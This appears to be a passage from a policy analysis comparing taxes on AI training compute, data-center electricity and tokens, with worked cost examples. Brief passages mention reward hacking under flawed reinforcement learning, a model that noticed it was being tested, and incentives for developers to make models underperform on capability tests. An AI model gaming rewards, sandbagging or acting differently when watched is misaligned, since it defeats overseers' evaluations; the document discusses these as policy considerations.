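|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $0 | $0 |
| 11 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $220 million | $20 million |
| 20 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $400 million | $200 million |
| 50 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $1 billion | $800 million |

Suppose that each extra 10²⁵ FLOP would earn the developer $50 million after its ordinary costs. With the exemption, the developer would keep $30 million of that after tax, so it would continue past the line. With the notch, a run of 11 × 10²⁵ FLOP would earn an extra $50 million but owe $220 million in tax. The developer would break even only at about 17 × 10²⁵, so it would either stop at the line or go well past it. Models would bunch just below the line, as Ludlow's houses did at nine windows.

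Taxing only the compute above a threshold is safer than a notch, which taxes the whole run once it crosses the threshold. A notch might suit a government that believes danger begins at a particular size, but the evidence on training compute doesn't identify one. Taxing only the excess also limits the effect of measurement errors, so if an auditor finds that a developer used 1 percent more compute than it declared, the extra tax is small wherever the run falls relative to the threshold.

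### How fast the measure goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests, and then assumed a simple relationship:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Comparing models of different sizes within each of three Llama families, whose members share the same methods and data, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Better methods therefore cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, every year.

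At that pace, a developer could match the ability of a model trained with 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year later using 10²⁶ FLOP, exactly the American threshold. After three years, it would need about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the European threshold. To keep covering models of the same ability, lawmakers would have to lower the threshold by about 14 percent a month.

The sixfold figure is uncertain. The three Llama families gave rates of about fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, which learn from another model's output, and assumed that better methods help small and large runs equally. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many methods help more as runs get bigger. In the article's invented example, a technique improves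 efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. So an average across many models may not describe the largest runs, which are the ones a levy would tax.

Figures from Anthropic are consistent with the sixfold estimate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published data on how its models have improved. He was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies agree on limits to slow development. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that set performance records. 机器之心 reports that outsiders have often overestimated the compute, and that Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single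 run.

"Most" allows for exceptions, and one commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum discussion of the disclosure, guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, did pass 10²⁶. If so, a levy starting there would apply to the company's strongest models but miss most of the rest. According to the forum post, the count includes post-training, so the figure isn't low because that stage was left out.

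A lower line would catch more of these models, and Anthropic has asked since June 2026 for the rules on large developers to start at 10²⁵ FLOP. The technology investor David Sacks objected to a draft bill with that line because it would eventually cover much smaller startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Kumar and Manning forecast in April 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. As more models cross a fixed line, a levy on a few leading developers becomes a tax on the industry, and lowering the line speeds this up. But if the line rises over time, models with abilities that were once the most dangerous would go untaxed.

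### How developers would reduce the bill

Developers' most obvious response is to research efficiency. If training costs $140 million and the levy adds another $140 million, halving the compute saves $140 million instead of $70 million. A carbon tax is meant to encourage this kind of saving, because burning less coal does less harm. But a training run does little direct harm apart from its use of power and water. The danger comes from the model, and training the same model with half the compute doesn't reduce it. If the more efficient method spreads, it also makes the model affordable to developers who couldn't have trained it before.

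Distillation is a second way to avoid the levy. A developer trains a large "teacher" model, then uses its answers to train a smaller "student" that keeps much of the teacher's ability. If the law counted only the student's own training, a developer could use a teacher trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to produce many lightly taxed students. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* finds that existing rules often fail to count distillation and synthetic data, which is training text that another model wrote. Adding the teacher's compute to every student's would count the same operations repeatedly. It makes more sense to tax the teacher once, when the developer trains it, whether or not it is released. That still wouldn't cover students trained on the answers of a foreign teacher or one that anyone can download.

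Splitting a run is harder under a rule like the hackathon team's, which counts a model's whole history. But developers might train several specialist models, each below the threshold, and combine them. The team doubted that anyone could build a highly general system this way. Updated versions are a more ordinary problem. The commenter in the forum discussion suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI both keep training existing models to make new ones. A law that gave each new version its own exemption would encourage smaller and more frequent updates.

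Developers can also train less and let the model work longer on each answer. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters produces 10,000 extra tokens of reasoning per answer. At two operations per parameter for each token, that adds 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to each answer, or 2 × 10²⁵ over ten billion answers. The levy wouldn't apply to this extra computation, but the developer has to pay for it with every answer, which limits how much training it can replace.

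Developers could move training abroad more easily than they could move the computers that serve customers, because training doesn't keep users waiting for replies. A government could discourage such moves by taxing any large model sold in the country, wherever the developer trained it. The government would then have to rely on figures about training from foreign developers whose data centers it couldn't inspect.

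The wording of the law could also push developers toward a riskier kind of training. Epoch AI notes that pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. Post-training now includes much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from scores on its attempts. 机器之心 reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 140.5. A levy on pre-training alone would have missed that gain.

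In a discussion of limits on pre-training, Kaplan warns that companies would respond by applying more reinforcement learning to smaller models. If that training scores behavior in a flawed way, a model can learn to raise its score by misbehaving. An automated audit scored four models for misbehavior, with lower numbers meaning less of it. From the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to the largest, Fable 5.2, the scores were 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, and Fable 5.2 may have behaved well because it was also the best at noticing that it was being tested. The result is still suggestive enough that a levy should apply the same rate to all training.

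A levy on large training runs would miss most of what AI companies spend on research. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, most of it for research and development. At an illustrative $140 million per run, the whole bill would have covered about 64 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies use much of their other research compute for small experiments, many of which are meant to make the next large run cheaper. The levy would leave these experiments untaxed and make their results more valuable.

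### Testing and safety research

The main advantage of taxing training compute rather than measured capability is that developers would have no direct reason to make their models underperform. A developer would owe the same levy however well its model scored on tests. More testing would not raise the levy either, because ordinary testing is inference, not training. Developers could still have an indirect reason to prefer modest scores if lawmakers lowered the compute threshold whenever small models did surprisingly well. The industry as a whole would then gain from modest scores, but the effect is probably small because each company would bear the full loss of business from looking weak.

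Some safety work involves training. Testers may train a finished model to stop refusing requests, to learn what someone who stole it could do with it. Researchers deliberately build models with unwanted behaviors to study how to detect them, and developers give models extra training to make them safer. If the compute for this work counted toward the same total as the original training, a notch could make it expensive. Suppose a developer has used 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wants to spend another 0.2 × 10²⁵ on safety training. At the earlier rate, a notch that taxed the whole run once it reached 10²⁶ FLOP would leave the developer owing $202 million. If the tax applied only to the excess over 10²⁶, the developer would owe $2 million.

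An exemption for safety work would remove even that, but someone would have to decide what qualifies. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, reduces some dangers and also improves the product. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a way to measure such categories, though for limits on AI research rather than a tax. Companies would log every job on their chips, with its user, model and purpose, and classify it as capabilities research or something else. Dean and Larsen accept that determined cheating would defeat their basic version, but argue that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent. A tax exemption would also tempt companies to cheat, because each job they relabeled as safety research would save them money. A generous exemption by size would be simpler for small experiments, but large safety projects and safety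 training on a model already above the threshold would remain hard cases.

### The wider argument over taxing compute

Most economists who criticize a "compute tax" mean something broader than a levy on training runs, which could include taxes on chips or data centers' electricity. *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Albrecht, 2026) restates the case against taxing inputs and adds one against taxing capital. When investors can easily put their money elsewhere, a tax on equipment reduces investment, and workers bear the tax through lower wages. Subsidizing compute may even be justified, because companies that use it make discoveries that benefit others, but Albrecht distrusts such arguments and doesn't recommend a subsidy. A company with 1,000 workers currently pays more tax than one that earns the same revenue with 1,000 machines. If the tax system favors machines over people, Albrecht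 would correct that directly.

Albrecht also doubts that anyone could define taxable compute, since phones and video games use compute too. This objection is weaker against a levy on large training runs, because no gaming computer will perform 10²⁶ operations in its owner's lifetime. Defining taxable compute would still cause disputes, though, over which operations belong to which model.

The incidence differs as well. Once a developer has trained a model, the levy doesn't raise the cost of producing each additional answer, so shareholders would probably bear most of it at first. If developers then trained fewer large models, customers would later face higher prices or worse products.

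In *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, ITIF, a technology policy institute in Washington, doubts that governments need the money. It calculates that labor's share of income, now about 57 percent, would have to fall by five percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined. The share has fallen by about 0.1 percent a year over the past 73 years. ITIF also expects the tax to slow productivity growth and push investment to countries such as Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates. The evidence about labor's share is a good reason not to impose the tax today, but it can't show how much the share would fall if AI replaced workers faster than any earlier technology did.

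One reply to Albrecht starts from that possibility. It proposes a temporary tax on AI hardware if employment suddenly collapses, while accepting that the tax would be inefficient in normal times. Tax revenue would drop just as millions of people needed support, and the government could face a debt crisis. The government would turn to the hardware tax only after a 30 percent VAT, a 2 percent tax on land values and a 35 percent corporate tax had still left a gap of $1 trillion. Companies need years to move data centers, so a short tax wouldn't drive many away. If AI then made the country much richer, the lost efficiency would hardly matter.

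This is a reasonable answer to Albrecht, who doesn't consider an emergency, but it gives little support to a levy on training runs. Suppose ten companies each spent $1 billion a year on taxable runs. Even a 100 percent levy would raise only $10 billion, or 1 percent of the gap. Total compute is a much larger base. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending alone at close to $40 billion a year. A government can also tax chips that a company already owns, whereas a developer can avoid a temporary levy on training by waiting for it to expire. That delay would defeat the purpose of the levy in a fiscal emergency, but it would be the best reason to have one if a government wanted to give researchers a year to work on safety.

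## Taxing data centers and their electricity

A tax on training runs depends on records that developers keep themselves. Electricity is easier to tax because utilities already meter it. Virginia began taxing data centers' electricity on July 1, 2026. The state has 570 data centers, more than anywhere else in the world, according to Inside Climate News' *Virginia Senate Proposes to End Data Center Tax Exemption in January*.

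### Virginia's tax

The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) charges operators 1.1 cents for each kilowatt-hour a data center uses. It covers facilities with at least a megawatt of power and cooling equipment, unless they mainly provide internet access or communications, and it ends on July 1, 2028. Several companies may own, run or occupy the same building, so the state collects from whichever holds the utility account. Donnellan (2026), in *Virginia's power tax exposes policy trade-offs*, advises companies that share buildings to check what their contracts say about passing on the cost.

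The state keeps at most $600 million a year and refunds any excess to operators in proportion to what each paid. Donnellan calculates that collections would reach the cap at 54.5 terawatt-hours a year, an average load of about 6.2 gigawatts. Above that level, operators in effect split a fixed bill. If data centers used 80 terawatt-hours, they would pay $880 million and get back $280 million, less administrative costs, which would lower the effective rate from 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour to about 0.75 cents.

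Virginia's budget assumes that the state will keep the full $600 million each year, but the first collection was far below that pace. *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly* (Scott, 2026) reports that the State Corporation Commission received about $26 million for July and August instead of roughly $100 million. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, $26 million corresponds to an average load of 1.6 gigawatts, and $100 million to 6.1 gigawatts. Data centers are very unlikely to have cut their electricity use by three-quarters within weeks. Late payments, disputes over who owes the tax or an inflated forecast are more likely explanations. It is also too early to tell whether the tax has changed where companies build.

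Revenue from Virginia's tax on data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates for 200,000 Virginians. Yancey (2026), in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates for 200,000*, warns that this could give the state a stake in seeing more data centers built. The tax's cap limits that stake, because once collections reach $600 million, another data center adds nothing to the state's general fund. But at the pace of the first two months, Virginia would collect only about $156 million a year, so each new data center still adds revenue for now. Some local governments already depend on the industry. Loudoun County expects $1.3 billion in taxes from data centers this year (Sowers 2026, *Virginia pushes back on data centers*).

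### Proposals in Congress

Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, introduced the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (H.R. 10102) in August. It would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour at any data center with a capacity or peak load above 1 megawatt. The revenue would go in equal parts to conservation, housing, hazardous waste cleanup, highways and loan guarantees for energy projects. The legislation tracker LegiScan lists one sponsor and no action beyond referral to committees.

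The tax would apply to every kilowatt-hour once a facility passed 1 megawatt, so the threshold is a notch, where the annual tax on a center running at full load jumps from zero to about $88,000. That could matter to a small operator, but the saving would hardly justify dividing a 100-megawatt center into a hundred separate facilities.

Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Salinas projects revenue of $1.76 billion a year. At 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, that implies 176 terawatt-hours of taxable electricity. *Photons = Tokens* estimated that AI used 53 to 76 terawatt-hours in the United States in 2024. On those figures, more than half of the tax would fall on computing other than AI.

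In a Time column in May, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed an excise tax on data centers' energy (Fulton, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*). The largest operators would pay the most (Particle.news, *Warren Proposes Energy Tax on Data Centers to Fund Worker Protections*). If that meant a higher rate for big companies, they would have a reason to rent space from smaller ones instead of running their own centers. A law could prevent this by basing the rate on who uses the computers.

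Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the top Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, would tax data center operators' gross receipts instead of their electricity. The committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, which Wyden released on August 6, describes a tax at a "low single-digit rate". It would also remove several tax benefits from new data centers, including 100 percent bonus depreciation. The staff promised draft legislation for the fall, but none appears to have come out by early December.

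Receipts are harder to measure than electricity. A company that runs its own AI service in its own data center has no customer for the computing, so it could report zero receipts. For the largest companies, Wyden's staff would therefore calculate a minimum from the center's costs plus a profit margin, and tax the higher of that minimum and actual receipts. The same rule would cover a center that sold more than half its services to one very large customer, which would make renting from a smaller operator less useful as a way to avoid the minimum.

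### What a 100-megawatt center would pay

A data center that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours. It would owe $8.76 million a year under H.R. 10102, and in Virginia it already owes $9.64 million before any refund.

The center's hardware costs far more. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the center holds about 71,000 chips. At an assumed $42,000 per chip, including servers and networking, the hardware costs about $3 billion. Data centers typically replace their computers every three years, according to Inside Climate News, so the hardware costs about $1 billion a year. The federal tax would add less than 1 percent to that. Virginia's $600 million cap is similarly small, at less than 2 percent of the $33.2 billion in equipment and software that the state reports data centers bought free of sales tax in fiscal 2025.

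Ending bonus depreciation would cost the center more. Companies ordinarily deduct the cost of computers over several years, but bonus depreciation lets them deduct the full cost in the first year. This cuts the first year's tax by $630 million on $3 billion of hardware at the 21 percent corporate tax rate. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years would cut tax by $126 million a year. The total is the same, but a profitable company that could earn 8 percent on the money would lose about $87 million in present value by waiting.

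| Measure | Cost to the 100-megawatt center |
|---|---|
| H.R. 10102 | $8.76 million a year |
| Virginia's tax, before refunds | $9.64 million a year |
| Wyden's receipts tax, at an assumed 2% and $2 per chip-hour | About $25 million a year |
| Ending bonus depreciation | About $87 million for each $3 billion of hardware |

Wyden's staff call bonus depreciation unnecessary for data centers because companies are building them so quickly anyway. The Real Estate Roundtable's *Roundtable Weekly* replies that the rule applies to a broad range of investments, so excluding only data centers would be a penalty. Tax theory gives some support to both sides. A cash-flow tax also lets companies deduct investments immediately, but it doesn't let them deduct interest. US law lets them deduct much of their interest as well, so a data center built with borrowed money can receive a subsidy.

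### What an electricity meter can't separate

Virginia's law and H.R. 10102 tax everything a data center runs, so neither has to define AI. A tax on AI alone would need a definition, and Senator Mark Warner of Virginia offered one in July in the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (S. 5054). The bill would end bonus depreciation for any "AI data center", defined as a facility that has at least one graphics processor and devotes at least 20 percent of itself to AI.

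The bill doesn't specify whether the 20 percent refers to floor space, electricity, chips or time. A cloud company with many buildings could move AI jobs among them to keep some below 20 percent. The bill also exempts buildings with a Gold or Platinum certificate under LEED, a rating system for green buildings. With tens of millions of dollars at stake, many operators would probably seek the certificate and run the same models as before.

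Separating training from inference is even harder, because an operator can use the same chips to train a model overnight and answer customers' questions in the morning. The tax authority could tell the two apart only from the operator's job records, so a higher rate on training would tempt companies to label training jobs as inference. An exemption for safety research would similarly tempt them to label other jobs as safety research.

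### Efficient chips, private generators and relocation

Operators can reduce an electricity tax by using less power. Chips that did the same work with 20 percent less electricity would save the 100-megawatt center about $1.75 million a year in tax under H.R. 10102. At an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, they would also save $14 million on the power itself, so the tax adds little to the incentive operators already have. Where the grid can't supply more power, an operator would probably use the electricity saved to run more chips. The center would then do 25 percent more computing and owe the same tax.

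An operator could also generate its own electricity. Virginia taxes that too, relying on operators to report their use and state agencies to check the figures. H.R. 10102 would tax all electricity a data center uses, including power generated on site, according to Salinas's press release. These rules remove the tax advantage of a private gas turbine, but they also tax power from a center's own solar panels at the same rate as power from gas.

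Companies could build elsewhere, and the industry has often warned that they will. When Virginia's Senate proposed ending the sales tax exemption, an industry group said this would "effectively halt investment", according to PBS's *Virginia has a data center boon*. That same month, Amazon bought more land in the state for a data center. Such threats are also less credible now that other states are considering restrictions of their own, according to E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*. Virginia kept the exemption, which operators valued at $1.94 billion in fiscal 2025. That is more than three times the maximum the state can keep from the electricity tax. Centers that open after June 2028 won't owe the electricity tax unless lawmakers renew it.

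A federal tax would remove the incentive to move between states but not to move abroad. Leddy reports that the Tax Foundation, a research group, expects the Warner and Wyden proposals to push investment overseas because neither covers foreign data centers. Wyden's staff leave open how to treat those centers, although they would tax services sold to Americans from data centers in space. The risk depends on the size of the tax, and a charge of less than 1 percent of hardware costs is unlikely to send many centers abroad on its own, but losing bonus depreciation would cost about 3 percent. Some foreign governments are also raising their charges. Donnellan notes that Sweden and Norway have ended reduced electricity taxes for data centers, and that Finland planned to do so in July 2026.

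### Local costs and AI risks

An electricity tax fits the harm data centers do to their neighbors better than it fits the dangers of AI, because strain on the grid and pollution from power plants both rise with electricity use. But Virginia's flat rate matches even these harms only roughly, because utilities build power lines and plants for the hours of highest demand. If the 100-megawatt center cut its load by 40 megawatts during the 50 busiest hours of the year, it would use 2 million fewer kilowatt-hours and save $22,000 in Virginia tax. If keeping a megawatt of capacity available costs $100,000 a year, the same cut could reduce grid costs by up to $4 million.

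Utility charges can follow these costs more closely. From January 2027, large electricity users in Virginia must pay for at least 85 percent of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve and 60 percent of the generation, according to the American Action Forum's *Virginia’s New Data Center Electricity Rate Class*. Aton's *Virginia to offload more grid costs onto data centers* (2026) reports that regulators have also ordered Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, to develop a way to charge data centers for equipment built to serve them, such as substations. To address air pollution, the state Senate considered a fee on data centers' diesel generators, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026). Lawmakers later settled on the electricity tax.

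The neighbors don't necessarily receive the money either, since it goes into Virginia's general fund. A Republican legislator plans a bill to pass the money on to residential electricity customers, but Senate leaders think the bill is unlikely to succeed (Beyer, 2026, *Cornett says he’ll introduce a bill to pass proceeds of the state’s*).

The tax has almost no connection to what a model can do. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP that used 29,000 chips for 100 days would consume about 97 million kilowatt-hours, again assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip. H.R. 10102 would charge about $1 million for it, less than 1 percent of the run's illustrative $140 million cost. A center that used the same amount of electricity to store videos would owe the same tax. If the developer published the trained model, someone could run it for harmful purposes on 700 chips without reaching the bill's 1-megawatt threshold.

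For the same reason, the tax gives developers almost no reason to test less or hide their results. A safety test that ran on 1,000 chips for a week would add about $2,350 to the tax bill, whatever the result. But the tax doesn't reward safety spending either.

Electricity records could still help regulators check what developers report about training. Warner's bill would require data centers of 25 megawatts or more to report their monthly electricity use, and the government would publish the figures. A site that used only 20 million kilowatt-hours over several months could not have carried out the whole 97-million-kilowatt-hour run in those months. High electricity use would prove less, because the center might have been serving customers instead of training a model.

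## A fixed charge per token

A token tax would use the token counts that AI companies already keep for billing. Unlike an electricity meter, these counts can distinguish a chatbot from video storage. People use the name "token tax" for two different taxes. The investor Mark Cuban has proposed a fixed sum per token. Three researchers at the University of Oxford have proposed a percentage of what customers pay for tokens, which works much more like a sales tax. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists the token tax separately from a tax on AI revenue, but the Oxford version has features of both.

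### The Oxford design

In *Token Taxes*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argued in March that token taxes could effectively reduce the economic risks of advanced AI, such as the loss of tax revenue. In their June revision, *Position*, they argued only that researchers should prioritize studying the tax.

The government would add a percentage to the price of tokens at the point of sale. If a customer buys $1 of tokens and the rate is 10 percent, the AI company pays 10 cents. The money would go to the country where the customer is, so Greece or Argentina could tax an American developer whose data centers are elsewhere. AI companies with little revenue would be exempt. Sales to other businesses would also be exempt, for the reason Korinek and Lockwood give against taxing inputs.

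The business exemption conflicts with another of the paper's aims. *Position* describes the token tax as a kind of robot tax, which is meant to stop the tax system from favoring machines over workers. But a company that replaces its customer service staff with a chatbot is a business customer, so it would pay no token tax and would have as much reason to replace them as before.

Under the paper's proposal, the cloud companies whose chips run most models would record how many tokens each developer's models processed, work out the tax and report it to the government. A cloud company would first try a "black-box" audit, which checks the developer's token count against independent logs without looking inside the model. If that failed, it would assume an average number of tokens for that type of model, an idea the paper takes from Norway's "norm" taxes. The last resort would be a "white-box" audit,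 in which the developer would have to show outside auditors how the model produced its answers.

The second stage has a notch. Suppose a developer that reports fewer than 1,000 tokens per request is taxed on a norm of 2,000. A developer that reports 1,000 then pays tax on 1,000, but one that reports 999 pays tax on 2,000. A dishonest developer would report exactly 1,000 to avoid the norm, and an honest one whose model gave short answers would pay too much.

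*Position* concedes that nobody has yet made the first two stages work, so for now every audit would have to be white-box, which raises intellectual property problems. Yet a table in the paper rates the token tax's auditability as high. Some developers also own the data centers they use. Under the paper's proposal, the combined company would have the same duties, so it would audit itself.

Much of this machinery may be unnecessary, because a 10 percent tax on sales requires the tax office to know what customers paid, and it can get that from ordinary accounts without counting tokens. Customers who don't pay by the token are harder to tax. Many people use chatbots for free or through a flat subscription, and they are the final consumers the Oxford tax is meant to reach. A government could tax the subscription instead, but that would be an ordinary sales tax and would raise nothing from free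 users.

*Position* also compares its token tax with a tax on the arithmetic used for inference, measured in FLOP. Suppose a model writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens, and the developer then halves the computing this takes. The FLOP tax would fall by half, even though the website is worth as much as before. *Position* expects the token tax to stay the same because the model still produces 1,000 tokens. That is true of a fixed sum per token, but the paper's tax is a percentage of the price, so it would fall whenever the developer passed the saving on to customers. If the price dropped from $40 to $20 per million tokens, a 10 percent tax would drop from $4 to $2. *Position* accepts that a FLOP tax may be easier to audit, and would welcome a combination of the two.

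### Cuban's and Steyer's proposals

In May 2026 Cuban proposed a federal tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens on commercial AI providers, Digital Today reports. Open-source models and models that people run on their own devices would be exempt. Cuban expected the tax to raise about $10 billion a year at first, to reduce the federal debt or help workers affected by AI. He also hoped it would push companies to use less energy.

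The revenue estimate is plausible. ranbeer, in *taxing the machine*, estimates that the market for model access was about 1.5 quadrillion tokens a month in late 2025, or 18 quadrillion a year. At 50 cents per million tokens, the tax would raise $9 billion a year. Some of those tokens presumably came from exempt models or went to customers abroad, but token use has also been growing quickly. Even $10 billion is only about half of 1 percent of the $1.8 trillion US payroll taxes raise.

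Tom Steyer, a Democratic candidate for governor of California, made a vaguer proposal the same month. In *A Jobs Guarantee for the AI Era* (2026), his campaign promised to ask voters to approve a token tax on corporate AI use, at "a fraction of a cent for every unit of data". The money would have gone into a state sovereign wealth fund, with some of it reserved for jobs in areas such as housing and clean energy. This is nearly the reverse of the Oxford design, because it would tax businesses' use of AI and probably spare households'.

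The campaign gave no rate, and Steyer said the details would have to be negotiated, according to Gizmodo. If a "unit of data" is a token, a fraction of a cent could be a very large tax. A tenth of a cent per token is $1,000 per million tokens, 25 times what Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2's output. Cuban's maximum is 50 cents per million. Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan, also described a token tax as a fraction of a cent per token, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026). Neither candidate is likely to have meant a tenth of a cent, but a bill would have to specify the rate.

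Steyer lost the June 2 primary before he could put the tax to voters (Ballotpedia, 2026), and Xavier Becerra won the California governorship in November (Bradley and Fortin-Caldera, 2026). The idea still has prominent supporters. Bill Gates recently called for a tax on tokens and robots, and complained that the present tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines" (Fortune, 2026).

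### What falling prices do to a fixed charge

A fixed charge per token is a larger share of the price when tokens are cheaper. The table compares Cuban's maximum rate with a 2 percent tax, and the two would collect the same amount if tokens cost $25 per million.

| Price per million tokens | 50-cent charge as a share of the price | What a 2 percent tax would collect |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | 2% | 50 cents |
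| $5 | 10% | 10 cents |
| 50 cents | 100% | 1 cent |
| 12.5 cents | 400% | a quarter of a cent |

In a reply to Cuban summarized by The AI Daily Brief, the writer David Friedman argues that token prices have fallen about 200-fold a year for two years. At that pace, tokens that cost $25 would cost 12.5 cents a year later, and the charge would rise from 2 percent to 400 percent of the price. The government could cut the rate as prices fell, but if it cut the rate 200-fold, customers would have to use 200 times as many tokens for revenue to stay the same.

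A fall that steep makes sense only if it measures the price of matching an older model's abilities with a newer, cheaper one. The list prices of the leading models have fallen much more slowly, with Fable's falling by a fifth from one version to the next. The FinOps Foundation, which advises companies on technology spending, no longer considers falling token prices the main concern for budgets in 2026, because developers have stopped selling below cost to win customers. In April, for example, Anthropic stopped including token allowances in its enterprise plans. A 50-cent charge would therefore stay small for the best models and become prohibitive for the cheapest.

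A fixed charge per token would change which models people choose. Suppose a strong model costs $40 per million tokens and a weak one costs 50 cents, so the strong model is 80 times as expensive. A charge of 50 cents per million tokens would raise the prices to $40.50 and $1, making the strong model only about 40 times as expensive. Some customers would then switch to the strong model for work the weak one could do. Developers often use small, cheap models to monitor larger ones, so a charge that covered monitoring could double the cost of monitoring while barely raising the cost of the model being monitored.

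A fixed charge per token could also exceed the price of a flat subscription. In June, DSHR's Blog (2026) quoted figures from the writer Ed Zitron showing that someone with a $200-a-month Anthropic subscription could use $8,000 of tokens at list prices. If those tokens cost an average of $8 per million, the subscriber would use a billion of them, and the charge would be $500 a month, compared with $4 for a 2 percent tax on the subscription. Anthropic would have to raise the price or limit heavy users.

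### How to make the count smaller

A developer chooses how its model divides text into tokens, so it has some control over how much per-token tax it owes. The software that divides the text, called a tokenizer, has a fixed vocabulary of text fragments. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Llama 2, whose tokenizer splits the word "Tokens" into "Tok" and "ens", although its vocabulary also allows "Tok", "en" and "s". A model could produce three tokens while its developer reported two, and the customer would see the same word.

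A developer could also design a tokenizer with longer fragments. If the average token held twice as much text, the tax on a page would fall by half. *Position* doesn't treat this as a problem, since a model that needs fewer tokens usually uses less energy. That is reasonable when the model takes fewer steps, but it doesn't apply when a developer changes only the reported count. Fragment length also has a practical limit, because a larger vocabulary means each step requires more compute and the model has fewer examples of each fragment to learn from.

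Existing tokenizers differ enough to make a uniform charge unfair. MBI Deep Dives' *Token Cost Conundrums* notes that Claude Opus 4.7 may divide a prompt into two or three times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 does, so the same text could owe proportionally more tax. *TokLens* (Chiu 2026) compared 24 tokenizers across 15 languages and found stark disparities. Friedman points out that Mandarin can take two to three times as many tokens as English, and some less common languages 10 to 15 times as many. The Oxford researchers would set separate rates for each language and family of models, but those rates would need revising whenever a developer changed its tokenizer. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would instead tax tokens or revenue, whichever measure is higher, according to an interview on TaxProf Blog.

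Developers could save more tax by not billing for hidden reasoning. Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and customers often see only the answer. MPT Solutions' *Stop Paying by the Syllable* describes a request in which a model generates about 8,000 tokens of reasoning to find a bug and then 200 tokens of code to fix it. The developer bills for all 8,200. If it billed only for the visible tokens, at a higher price, it could collect the same revenue while its taxable count fell by almost 98 percent. *Position* lists hidden reasoning among the problems that auditors can't yet solve. A percentage tax avoids this problem because the customer's bill, and therefore the tax, would stay the same.

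Cached text also needs a rule. A 50-cent charge would be two and a half times Anthropic's price for reusing it, which would penalize one of the energy savings Cuban wants to encourage. But if the law exempted cached tokens, companies would try to get as much text as possible counted as cached. The economist Dmitrijs Kravcenko expects companies to reroute, cache or reclassify their work without using less AI (Kravcenko, in *As the US debates taxing AI, why should Latvia care?*).

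A lower token count also does not always save energy. Under the rule of two operations per active parameter per token, a model with 10 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to produce 10,000 tokens. A model with 100 billion active parameters that finishes the same job in 5,000 tokens needs 10¹⁵ FLOP. Switching to the larger model would halve the tax but use five times as much computing. If the aim is to save electricity, a tax on electricity would do it more directly.

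### Foreign providers and local models

Friedman also argues that a tax on American providers would effectively subsidize foreign ones, because American companies would route their requests abroad. Palmer Luckey, founder of the defense company Anduril, made the same objection to Cuban and added that developers already have enough reason to be efficient.

Customers would be more likely to leave if they now pay little per token. A charge of 50 cents per million tokens would raise a $40 price by a little over 1 percent, which is hardly worth changing suppliers to avoid, but it would double a 50-cent price. The tax base would therefore shrink most among cheap models, which are also the easiest to replace with an open-weight model. A company that used a trillion of these cheaper tokens a year would pay $500,000 in tax, enough to hire engineers to run an open-weight model on its own machines.

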